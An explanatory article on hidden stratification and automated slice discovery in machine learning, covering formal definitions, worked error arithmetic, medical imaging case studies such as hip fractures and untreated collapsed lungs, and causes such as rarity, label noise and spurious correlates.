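# Hidden Stratification and Automated Slice Discovery: Finding Where a Model's Errors Concentrate

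## What an average score can hide

A radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray model's mistakes found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The model had scored well on the test images overall but did much worse on the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

This kind of failure is called hidden stratification. One label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the model performs differently on them, which the overall score does not reveal. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reported the X-ray case in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* and brought the term into medical machine learning. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon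 trace the term to genetics, where it describes unrecognised variation within a population that complicates genomic analysis. Slice discovery uses algorithms to search for the groups of cases on which a trained model fails in this way.

### Labels, slices and scores

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A superclass is a class that developers train the model to predict, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), and a subclass is a distinct kind of case within it, such as "pneumothorax without a chest drain". The image benchmark CIFAR-100 has labels at both levels. Its 60,000 pictures fall into 20 superclasses of five equally common subclasses each, so dolphins are one fifth of the superclass "marine mammals". Most datasets label only the superclasses. In an example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid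 tumours, which look different and have different implications for the patient.

A slice is any group of examples that share an attribute, whether or not they share a class. Images of healthy lungs that show a chest drain are one slice, and night-time photographs are another. An error slice is one on which the model does markedly worse than elsewhere. Some writers instead use "subgroup", "subpopulation" or "stratum", which Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* treats as largely interchangeable with "slice".

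Developers measure a classifier on a test set, which consists of labelled examples that they kept out of training. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, so it makes too few mistakes there to study. Sensitivity is the share of positive examples that the model flags, and specificity is the share of negative examples that it doesn't flag. Both depend on the threshold above which the model's output counts as a "yes". ROC AUC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

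An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input, such that similar inputs get similar lists. Clustering algorithms sort points into groups by closeness, without labels. Applied to embeddings, they can group images that nobody has annotated, and much of slice discovery starts with this step.

Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with maximising accuracy on the subclass where the model does worst. A model can have excellent average accuracy and still do poorly on that subclass, and nobody can compute the lowest subclass accuracy without knowing which examples belong to which subclass.

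### How little a failing slice moves the total

If slices divide up a test set so that every example belongs to exactly one of them, then

overall error = sum over slices of (share of the slice × error on the slice).

Suppose a slice, such as one kind of patient, makes up 2% of the cases, and a model is wrong on half of that slice and on 2% of everything else. Its overall error is 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0296, or 2.96%, compared with 2% if the slice were as easy as the rest. If the model instead gets every case in the slice wrong, the overall error rises to only 3.96%, and accuracy falls from about 97% to about 96%. On a test set of 1,000 examples, sampling error alone is about as large as that drop. A larger test set would measure the overall error more precisely, but the slice would still have only 2% of the weight in the average.

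The same identity holds for sensitivity if the slices divide up the positive cases. It also limits how high the error on a slice can be, which is the overall error divided by the slice's share. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a cancer detector with a sensitivity of 95% and an aggressive subtype that makes up 5% of all disease. The detector misses 5% of cancers, and all of those could be aggressive tumours. It would then catch no aggressive tumours but could still have the same overall sensitivity as a doctor who misses only slow-growing ones.

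Trained models can have gaps of this size. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained a model to spot neckties in photographs of celebrities, selected so that neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together. The model's specificity was 99.1% overall but 51.9% among people with glasses. By the identity, both figures can hold only if people with glasses make up less than 2% of the photographs without a tie (0.9 divided by 48.1).

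Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in the conference version of the 2019 paper, ran a similar check on CIFAR-100 by removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, from 0.78 to 0.64, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by 4 points. Dolphins are a fifth of that superclass, so their decline accounts for 2.8 of the 4 points. They are only a hundredth of the whole dataset, so the same decline lowers overall accuracy by 0.14 points, too little for anyone to notice.

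The overall error also depends on the mix of cases, which can differ between the test set and the place where the model is used. If the slice in the worked example made up 20% of the cases, the same model would have an overall error of 11.6%. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients. Its average over a general population might look fine, but a children's hospital should probably not use it.

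Empirical risk minimization (ERM) trains a model to reduce its average loss. Like the average error, this loss weights each slice by its share of the data, so a rare slice contributes little to it.

### The formal problem

When a dataset records the attribute that matters, the remedy is to score the model separately on each subset. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for this and notes that it requires metadata identifying the subsets. Such metadata are often missing. Many chest X-ray datasets, for example, do not record which images show a drain, so a developer would have to suspect the problem and go back to the images to test for it.

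Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave a formal statement of the task for this situation. Let X be an input, Y its label and h the trained classifier. Suppose that the data contain k slices, possibly overlapping, each of which captures a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. For a given slice, write S = 1 for the examples inside it and S = 0 for those outside. In the X-ray case there would be two such slices, one of collapsed lungs without a drain and one of healthy lungs with a drain. The model shows degraded performance on a slice if

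E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε.

The left side is the model's average score on the slice, and the right side is its average score on everything else, minus a margin ε. The inequality points this way because ℓ is a score such as accuracy, where higher is better, although the letter usually stands for a loss. The size of the margin depends on the application, and Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at 10 percentage points of accuracy in their experiments.

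A slice discovery method receives the trained classifier and a labelled dataset. It does not receive S. It returns a set of slicing functions, each of which maps an example and its label to 1 (in the slice) or 0 (out of it). Because the label is part of the input, a slicing function can put a healthy lung with a drain in a different group from a collapsed lung with a drain, even where the two pictures look much alike. The output counts as a success if, for every true slice, at least one slicing function ψ satisfies

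P(S = 1 | ψ(X, Y) = 1) > β.

In other words, a large enough share of what the function picks out, above some threshold β, really belongs to the slice.

This condition measures only precision, so a function that picks out ten members of a slice of five hundred can pass. It also doesn't penalize surplus slices, so on any fixed dataset a method that returned every image as its own slice would meet the condition but be useless. In practice the list has to be short enough for a person to go through. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes an early tool called Slice Finder, notes that even a handful of problematic slices can overwhelm a user who has to act on each one.

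Definitions also differ on what to compare the slice with. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* uses loss instead of accuracy and requires the slice's loss to exceed that of the whole population, slice included, by ε. The gap to the whole equals the gap to the rest multiplied by one minus the slice's share of the data, so the choice hardly matters for a small slice. In the worked example, the gap shrinks from 48 points to 47. But a slice that holds 40% of the data and lies 10 points below the rest is only 6 points below the whole, so it might meet one definition but not the other.

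### Underperformance and coherence

Slice discovery looks for slices that meet two requirements, either of which is trivial to meet alone. The model must underperform on the slice, and the slice must be coherent, meaning that its members share one concept that a person can name.

One line of code can find a group on which a model underperforms, by collecting every example the model got wrong. The error rate on that group is 100%. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this with a ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, on the task of telling cars from other objects. On a validation set (held-out data, like a test set) of 50,000 images, the model had a ROC AUC of 99.77% and made 155 errors at a threshold of 0.5. They print all 155 and invite the reader to find a trend, which is hard. Some of the pictures even seem to be cars that the dataset labels as something else. Sorting the errors into false alarms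 and misses takes little more work and gives two groups with very high error rates, but the examples within each group have nothing else in common. The 2022 paper includes a baseline of roughly this kind, ConfusionSDM, which only splits the data by true and predicted class.

Coherence alone is just as easy to achieve, since it does not require the model. Anyone can gather the photographs of red cars, or of cars at night. The group will be easy to name, but the model most likely handles it as well as any other.

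Finding a group that is both nameable and an error slice is hard because a dataset contains an enormous number of nameable groups, few of them are error slices, and the data doesn't include their names. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran their method, Domino, on the car classifier, using a shared embedding of images and text. The groups it returned included car interiors, vintage trucks and racing cars, as well as one whose members seemed to have nothing in common. The model may well do badly on that group, but a developer could do little about it.

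Developers need a name for a set of images that a model gets wrong before they can decide what to do about it. Stanford AI Lab observes that a company building self-driving cars may not care whether a model misses photographs of car interiors, whereas a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a great deal about racing cars. Once the sets are named, a developer can collect more pictures of racing cars and can decide that interiors do not matter.

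Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to test whether a model's errors concentrate in nameable groups more than in arbitrary ones. They trained a network on the 20 superclasses and found that its accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points below its accuracy on the superclass. They then shuffled the subclass labels at random within each superclass, which kept the groups the same size but made them meaningless. The variance in accuracy between groups fell by 66% on average, so errors do follow the meaningful divisions, at least on this dataset. But about a third of the variance remained after shuffling, so a search through many small groups will also find some that look bad by chance.

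Coherence is the harder requirement to define formally. The formal statement of 2022 assumes it by defining the true slices as groups that an expert would recognise. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* says a slice should be "as coherent as possible". *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures coherence to rank the slices that a method has found, since some of them reflect noise rather than a systematic weakness. It gives each slice two scores, one for how consistent its wrong predictions are and one for how tightly its members sit around their centre in an embedding. Both scores are proxies for coherence, and points can lie close together in an embedding for reasons that no physician would recognise.

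### Where the research came from

Slice discovery is slightly older than the medical work on hidden stratification, and it began with tabular data. Slice Finder, in 2018, searched data with named columns, either by growing a decision tree or by working through combinations of column values. Each slice was defined by a condition such as "nationality = Peruvian", so the examples in it automatically shared a recognizable trait. Images and audio have no such columns, so Sohoni and colleagues in 2020, and several groups soon after, used embeddings and looked for regions where errors were common.

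*HiBug2* (2025) calls these methods "slice-then-tag" because they form the group first and leave a person or a captioning model to work out what its members share. Large models that can describe images have since made the reverse order practical. "Tag-then-slice" methods first attach attributes to every image, then search combinations of those attributes for high error, much as Slice Finder did with its columns. This makes the groups coherent again, but the results depend on the quality of the attributes, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with each attribute added.

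## Failures on clinically important subclasses in medical imaging

Radiologists working by hand found most of the first well-documented medical cases of hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined three models that detect hip fractures, abnormalities of the arm and hand, and chest disease on X-rays. For the first two, a radiologist labelled the subclasses in the test data so that the team could score each one separately. They call this schema completion, where the schema is the dataset's set of labels. For the chest model, a radiologist looked for a pattern in the mistakes, a method they call error auditing. They also tried clustering, with mixed results.

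### Hip fractures

The hip fracture model was trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and had a ROC AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location on the thigh bone and by how far the broken pieces had moved. The model did worse on cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and on subtle fractures, in which the pieces have hardly moved.

| Fractures | Cases | Reported sensitivity | 95% interval |
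|---|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Cervical | 81 | 0.911 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard way to express uncertainty in a proportion. The reported sensitivities don't correspond to whole numbers of patients, so the intervals are based on the nearest counts, 631 of 643, 74 of 81 and 34 of 38.

Both subclass intervals lie below the overall figure, which agrees with the significance test Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report (p < 0.01), but the intervals are wide. The true sensitivity on subtle fractures could be as high as 96%, slightly below the overall figure, or as low as 76%, which would mean the model misses about one in four. The printed numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The radiologist's four grades of displacement cover all 643 fractures, but their sensitivities average to 0.988 instead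 of the overall 0.981, a difference of about four fractures.

The gap also depends on the threshold. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) report that the sensitivities for these subclasses at the chosen threshold differed significantly from the overall sensitivity, but the AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUC. At a threshold low enough to flag half of the healthy hips as fractured, the model caught all the cervical fractures and 95% of the subtle ones. So the model scores most of these fractures higher than most healthy hips, but it scores some of them below the chosen threshold.

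Doctors would most want help with subtle fractures. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) note in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* that the first X-ray fails to settle the diagnosis in up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture, mainly because some fractures are hard to see. Those patients need further imaging, and a delayed diagnosis may mean a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of death. The model found 99.6% of the severely displaced fractures, which doctors are much less likely to need help with.

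### Arm and hand X-rays

MURA is a public collection of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays from Stanford. Radiologists there labelled each study "normal" or "abnormal" during routine work, so the abnormal class mixes fractures, metal hardware, degenerative joint disease and tumours. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases with these two labels and tested it on another 714, which a radiologist had relabelled by type of abnormality. The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal hardware, 0.86 for fractures and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. An AUC of 0.76 means that the network rates a randomly chosen normal X-ray as more likely to be abnormal than a randomly chosen degenerative one about a quarter of the time.

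Degenerative disease was the most common of the three subclasses (43%) and hardware the least common (11%), so a model can fail on a common subclass as well as a rare one.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues nevertheless think this gap is unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding and rarely leads to rapid complications. The Stanford radiologists seem to have taken a similar view, since they marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) reports that the Stanford team privately suggested that many of the radiologists took "normal" to mean "normal for age". A model trained on their labels would learn to apply the same standard.

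This argument doesn't apply to the fractures, though. Their AUC of 0.86 was also below the overall figure, and a missed fracture can have consequences within days.

### What labelling in advance costs and misses

Schema completion measures a model's performance directly on every subclass in the schema. It requires subclass labels only for the test data, not for a large training set. A professional body could also agree on subclass definitions that every developer must use when reporting results.

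The main demand is for expert time. A radiologist has to label each test image, and the possible subclasses include types of disease and patient, treatments and scanners. On The Health Care Blog, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon suggested that attention to hidden stratification might make regulation more effective without dramatically increasing the burden on developers. In the conference version, however, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expect cost to limit how widely people use schema completion or error auditing.

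Existing records can replace some of this labelling, but only if they are complete and accurate enough. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* (2023) describes a test of screening software on retinal photographs from EyePACS, an established telemedicine platform. When the researchers wanted to break the results down by patient attributes, they found missing entries and impossible numerical values, because the records weren't designed for this. They describe cleaning up an existing dataset as extremely difficult.

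Testing a model on a schema's subclasses can't reveal failures on subclasses that the schema's author didn't think of. Someone who lists the varieties of collapsed lung might sort them by size and cause but overlook whether the patient has already had treatment. New treatments and diseases can also make a complete schema obsolete. Even when subclass labels exist, researchers may not use them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite a well-known 2017 skin-cancer classifier by Esteva and colleagues. Its dataset has labels for more than 2,000 diagnostic subclasses, but the published results cover only the top-level categories.

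### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In the chest X-ray example, a radiologist found a subclass on which the model performed poorly without using a schema. CXR14 is a public dataset of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions that software extracted from the written reports. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an existing model that reproduced a widely cited result on this dataset. The radiologist noticed how many of the missed cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) had no drain, then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as "drain" or "no drain". The model's AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. They report that 80% of the positive cases had a drain.

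An untreated collapsed lung can kill, but a patient with a chest drain already has a diagnosis and is at little further risk from the condition. An alert about such a patient gives the staff little new information, because they placed the drain.

In the 2020 version, even with the threshold set so that the model flags half of all the negative X-rays, it still misses 15% of the cases without drains, compared with 1% of the cases with drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues can easily imagine a regulator approving such a model based on its overall result, since the test images reflect the patients who have this diagnosis in a hospital.

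### Checking the pneumothorax figures

The three AUCs are hard to reconcile with one another. Since an AUC is a share of correctly ranked pairs, the overall figure has to be the weighted mean of the other two if 80% of the positives have drains and all three use the same negatives:

0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.906.

The reported figure is 0.87, and rounding can't account for the difference. The longer version, published at the ACM CHIL conference in 2020, repeats the numbers without explaining the discrepancy.

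The reported share of cases with drains may be wrong. An overall AUC of 0.87 would require about 59% of the positives to have drains, and the sensitivities at the lenient threshold (0.94 overall, 0.99 with a drain and 0.85 without) imply about 64%.

The 80% may have come from an earlier, much smaller sample. Oakden-Rayner's thesis reprints a review of the CXR14 labels in which a radiologist checked 50 images for each label. In that review, 80% of the pneumothorax images had drains, and the label was correct for 90% of the class but only 60% of the images without drains. The conference paper gives the same three percentages but applies the 90% to the cases with drains. It also lists the 90% and the 60% among the model's results as "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. At least some of these figures seem to describe the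 labels rather than the model.

The 60% figure also affects the main result, because if four in ten of the drain-free images labelled "pneumothorax" show no collapsed lung, some correct answers count as misses. Suppose the mislabelled images get the same distribution of scores as ordinary negatives. They would then outrank a random negative half the time, and the AUC of 0.77 would be a weighted average of 0.50 on the mislabelled images and 0.95 on the real ones. On that assumption, the model detects real drain-free cases about as well as cases with drains.

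That assumption probably overstates the model's performance. A lung that has recently re-expanded, for example, may look more like a collapsed lung than the average negative does. If the mislabelled images outrank 70% of the negatives instead of 50%, the AUC on the real cases is 0.82, which is still well below 0.94. The 60% may also rest on only about ten images, if it comes from the 50 that the radiologist checked. So the gap is probably real, but its size is less certain than the two published AUCs suggest. An error in the share of cases with drains would not affect the gap, since each subclass has its own AUC.

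### What an auditor can miss

Error auditing takes less work than schema completion because the specialist reviews only the model's mistakes and then labels only the groups that look worrying. It can also find subclasses that nobody would have listed in advance.

Error auditing depends heavily on what the auditor notices. A feature that appears in most of the errors may simply be common, so the auditor has to compare its frequency among the errors with its frequency among the correct predictions. Rare subclasses are even harder to detect. If one kind of fracture makes up 1% of a test set of 400 images and the model misses a quarter of those cases, the auditor sees a single error and can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. This particularly concerns Oakden-Rayner and colleagues because a rare subclass can be the one that matters most to patients.

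### Auditing the hip-fracture model

In 2022, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues combined the two techniques in a later test of the hip model. They compared the model with five radiologists on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without, none of which it had seen in training. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The model made ten errors, and its sensitivity (95.5%) and specificity (99.5%) were both higher than those of any individual doctor in the study.

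The team then did what they call an algorithmic audit. They described the system's purpose, listed the ways it could fail and the consequences of each, and broke the results down by age, sex and fracture type, using subtypes a radiologist had defined beforehand. A radiologist also reviewed every error.

The team saw nothing clearly abnormal in the breakdown. The model did better than the radiologists in every group except subtle fractures, where its AUC was 0.964 and theirs was 0.982. That agrees with the earlier finding, but the set had only nine subtle fractures. The radiologists also scored lower on severely displaced fractures (0.946) than on subtle ones, which is odd and another reason not to read too much into these comparisons.

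A review of the errors found more patients with abnormal bones or joints than expected. This group was missing from the schema, which described the fractures in detail but not the condition of the surrounding bone. The radiologist went back through the 400 images and found six such cases, with either severe deformities of the head of the thigh bone or Paget's disease, which disrupts bone renewal. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

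Six cases are too few to establish a rate. The 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%, and even that understates the uncertainty, because the radiologist defined the group after seeing that it contained errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that the finding may not be statistically reliable, but say the audit was meant to discover possible sources of failure, not to prove them. That is reasonable as long as someone then tests the model on more X-rays of abnormal bones.

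In another error, which was harder to categorize, the model missed an obviously displaced fracture that a doctor would be expected to see. Maps of the image regions that influenced the model suggested that it relied on the smooth curve along the inner edge of the bone, and in this patient the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve. The team offers this as a possible failure mode but notes that a single error can't show much.

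The model also missed a larger share of fractures at another hospital. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, its sensitivity at the threshold chosen in Adelaide was 75.0%, down from 95.5%. It missed ten of the 40 fractures, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say would make it clinically unusable there. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from before, and could not have revealed this problem because it does not depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised the sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%.

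All of this took place before any clinical use, and the team planned a randomised trial next. For systems already in hospitals, the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) describes a proposal that users and developers share responsibility for monitoring and auditing. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, evaluation on subsets is an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices.

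### Other clinical cases

Similar gaps appear in other kinds of imaging. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a 2018 system for head CT scans that was substantially worse at detecting subarachnoid bleeding when the patient also had epidural bleeding. Measuring performance separately for each kind of bleeding would miss this, because the weak subclass is patients with both.

Once an audit has exposed a subclass, later teams can include it from the start. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) evaluated a commercially available chest X-ray system on subgroups that included the presence of a drain and fractures of the ribs, collarbone, shoulder blade and upper arm. Developers can also build a model around the difficult cases, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did for nondisplaced fractures of the femoral neck in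 *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning System*. These fractures combine the location and the subtlety that the Adelaide model had trouble with.

Subclasses overlap, so breaking down errors by one attribute at a time can point to the wrong one. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) examines models that classify small patches of a mammogram as normal or abnormal. The models were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant association with misses. Density did affect the number of false alarms, so misses and false alarms may be concentrated in different subclasses.

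Skin-lesion models can have even larger gaps. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on HAM10000, a public set of skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses, and grouped the patients by age, sex and lesion location. One method, designed to protect weak groups, reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the seven diagnoses) of 68.7% but was right on only 26.8% of the images in its worst group. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because a group may contain a different mix of diagnoses, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 42-point gap. The best method in the comparison reached 49.4% on its worst group.

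These results come from a research dataset that records age, sex and lesion location. Li and colleagues point out that hospitals often run imaging models without this information.

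## Why errors collect in particular subclasses

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest four reasons why a model might do badly on a subclass. The subclass may be rare, its labels may be unreliable, or its distinguishing features may be subtle. Its members may also lack something that usually accompanies the label, as untreated collapsed lungs lack a chest drain. These are hypotheses, and none of the paper's X-ray cases isolates a single cause. Subtle hip fractures are also rare, and degenerative joint disease has both subtle features and poor labels. The researchers predicted that the model would do better on collapsed lungs with drains because those cases were more common, easier to recognise and better labelled.

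### Low prevalence

Standard training (ERM) minimizes the average loss, which falls when a change lowers the loss by 0.01 on 99% of the data, even if the change raises the loss by 0.98 on a subclass that makes up the other 1%.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) includes a more general result. Let R₁(f) and R₂(f) be the average losses of a model f on two groups, and let ρ be the first group's share of the data. ERM picks the model that minimises ρR₁(f) + (1 − ρ)R₂(f). As ρ rises, the gap R₂ − R₁ for the chosen model never shrinks. The paper states this for a group in which a shortcut gives the right answer and another in which it gives the wrong one, but it's true of any two groups. Take two shares ρ < ρ′, with best models f and f′. Each model has the lowest average loss at its own share, and adding those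 two inequalities gives

(ρ′ − ρ) × [(R₂ − R₁)(f′) − (R₂ − R₁)(f)] ≥ 0.

The gap can still be zero if one model is the best available for both groups, because ERM can then choose that model whatever each group's share of the data. So rarity causes trouble when the model can't represent what is best for both groups at once, or when the rare group has too few examples to learn from. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) treats rare subpopulations as a separate problem from spurious correlations, because a model can fail to learn a group that barely affects its training loss. In one of its datasets, most images are photographs and the minority are cartoons of the same kinds of object.

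The dolphin experiment on CIFAR-100 is the clearest evidence that rarity causes errors, since only the number of dolphins changed. Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute several real-world failures to rarity. For example, speech recognition systems do worse on African American speakers, a gap that researchers traced to the makeup of the training recordings.

The hip fractures are weaker evidence. The model found 95.7% of the subtrochanteric fractures, which lie further down the thigh bone and made up 5% of the total, but only 91.1% of the cervical fractures, which made up 13%. With only 29 subtrochanteric and 81 cervical cases, the difference could be chance, but it isn't evidence that the model did worse on the rarer type.

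### Poor label quality

The loss compares the model's output with the recorded label, so a model that minimises it learns the labelling mistakes too. Suppose an annotator has marked a random quarter of the positive cases in one subclass as negative. For a given input, the output that minimises the usual classification loss is the share of such inputs labelled positive. A case with a true probability p of being positive therefore gets an output of 0.75p. At a threshold of 0.5, the model still classifies clear positives correctly, because their output is close to 0.75, but it rejects cases with p between 0.50 and 0.67, which it would have accepted if the labels had been correct.

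This assumes that the model can recognise the subclass. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, write the mapping from image x to training label y as

P(y | x) = sum over groups a of P(y | x, a) × P(a | x).

If the group can be identified from the image, one of the P(a | x) terms is close to 1, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including any labelling mistakes in that group. If it can't, the model learns one blended rule, and the mislabelling slightly reduces accuracy for every group.

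They tested this on eleven combinations of a medical dataset and a patient attribute, mislabelling 25% of the positive cases in one group. They measured how well a network could identify the group from the image, and the AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. Where this AUC was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy as its members became easier to identify, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

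Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found the same pattern in mammograms. Their network classified breast tissue as dense or non-dense, and could identify the scanner's manufacturer perfectly when trained to. They took the patients in the second-densest category with Fujifilm images, which were 2.7% of the dataset, and relabelled 30% of them as non-dense. Sensitivity fell from 0.923 to 0.750 on Fujifilm images, but by less than 0.01 on the other two manufacturers' images. When they applied the same mislabelling to a random third of the images, which the network had no way to recognise, sensitivity in that third fell only from 0.916 to 0.910.

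A model can also perform poorly on a large mislabelled group if the labels used to set its decision threshold are wrong too. Hologic scanners produced 89% of the images, and Stanley and colleagues mislabelled images from this group. Sensitivity on the group was 0.898 when the threshold was chosen using correct labels, but 0.518 when it was chosen using labels with the same mistakes. A developer with only the flawed labels would choose the second threshold and have no reason to doubt it.

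The poor labels for degenerative cases in MURA fit this account. But the labels also caught a smaller share of the metal hardware (85%) than of the fractures (92%), yet the model detected hardware much better. Hardware is easy to see on an X-ray, which may have mattered more than the labels.

### Subtle distinguishing features

Some positive cases look almost the same as negative ones. Suppose one in five hip X-rays with a certain faint line shows a fracture, and nothing else in the image distinguishes the fractured hips from the healthy ones. The loss-minimising output for all of these X-rays is 0.2, so at a threshold of 0.5 the model misses the fractures, even with unlimited data and perfect labels.

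A model may also fail to learn a subtle feature that it could learn, because the obvious cases already bring the average loss down and learning the feature would lower it only slightly more. In that case, more examples or different training might help. The published gaps don't show which of these explanations applies. For instance, subtlety is a plausible reason why models miss architectural distortion in mammograms, but *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* doesn't measure how visible each distortion was.

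### Spurious correlates

A spurious correlate is a feature that occurs with the label in the data but is not part of what the label means. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 chest scans, 5% show the disease. A drain is visible in 80% of the diseased scans and 2% of the healthy ones.

| Scans | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 400 | 100 |
| Healthy | 190 | 9,310 |

The rule "drain means disease" correctly classifies 400 diseased scans with a drain and 9,310 healthy scans without one, for an accuracy of 9,710 / 10,000 = 97.1%. It misses all 100 untreated patients and raises a false alarm on all 190 healthy scans with a drain. A model that ignores drains and classifies scans by the appearance of the lung, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, has an accuracy of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 96.65%. This model would find about 90 of the 100 untreated patients, but a developer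 who chose by average accuracy would pick the drain rule.

A real network can use both the lung and the drain, but minimising the average loss still makes it treat the two kinds of patient differently. Diseased scans outnumber healthy ones by 2.1 to 1 when a drain is present, while healthy scans outnumber diseased ones by 93 to 1 when there is no drain. If the lung looks the same with or without a drain, the model with the best average performance calls a drain-free scan diseased only when the lung's appearance favours disease by more than 93 to 1. It calls a scan with a drain diseased unless the lung's appearance favours health by more than 2.1 to 1. The model will therefore miss a larger share of untreated cases, even though it reads every lung equally well.

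Training can also favour the shortcut because it's quicker to learn. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) shows this on artificial data in which a "core" feature determines the label and a spurious feature is scaled so that a model learns it much faster. A model trained by ERM relied mainly on the spurious feature. Discarding examples from the larger groups until that feature no longer correlated with the label made the model rely on the core feature instead.

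Many of the real failures that Eyuboglu and colleagues collected are of this kind. Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with violet ink before photographing them, so melanoma detectors learned to rely on the ink and did worse on unmarked lesions. Models that seemed to predict gender from photographs of the iris may have been detecting mascara.

### The slice types in later benchmarks

To test slice discovery methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues turned three of the four causes into recipes for creating error slices.

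| Slice type | How they create it | Range of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Reduce a subclass to a small share of its class | 1% to 10% of the class |
| Correlation | Discard examples until the label correlates with another attribute | Correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Noisy label | Corrupt labels at random within a subclass | 1% to 30% of labels |

A correlation slice contains every example where the attribute and the label disagree. In the invented table, these are the 290 scans that the drain rule misclassifies. The correlation between drain and disease in that table is 0.72, near the top of the range.

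These benchmarks have no slice type for subtle features, probably because discarding or relabelling examples can't make a fracture harder to see. A method's results on them are therefore weak evidence of how well it would find a subclass that is difficult because its features are subtle.

*Change is Hard* (2023) classifies the causes differently, into spurious correlations, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalisation. It does not include label noise. Attribute imbalance roughly corresponds to rare slices. Attribute generalisation covers attributes that are absent from the training data, which contribute nothing to the training loss, so reweighting the existing examples cannot help. The paper also notes that real datasets often combine several types, as the X-ray cases do.

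### A model of how hidden subclasses arise

Sohoni and colleagues model how data are generated so that they can prove results about the process. Each case begins with a list of yes-or-no attributes Z = (Z₁, …, Zₖ), and every combination of values is a subclass. Each attribute Zᵢ produces a feature Vᵢ whose distribution depends only on Zᵢ. A fixed function turns the features into the input X, such as an image, and another fixed function turns the attributes into the superclass label Y. The developer sees X and Y but not Z.

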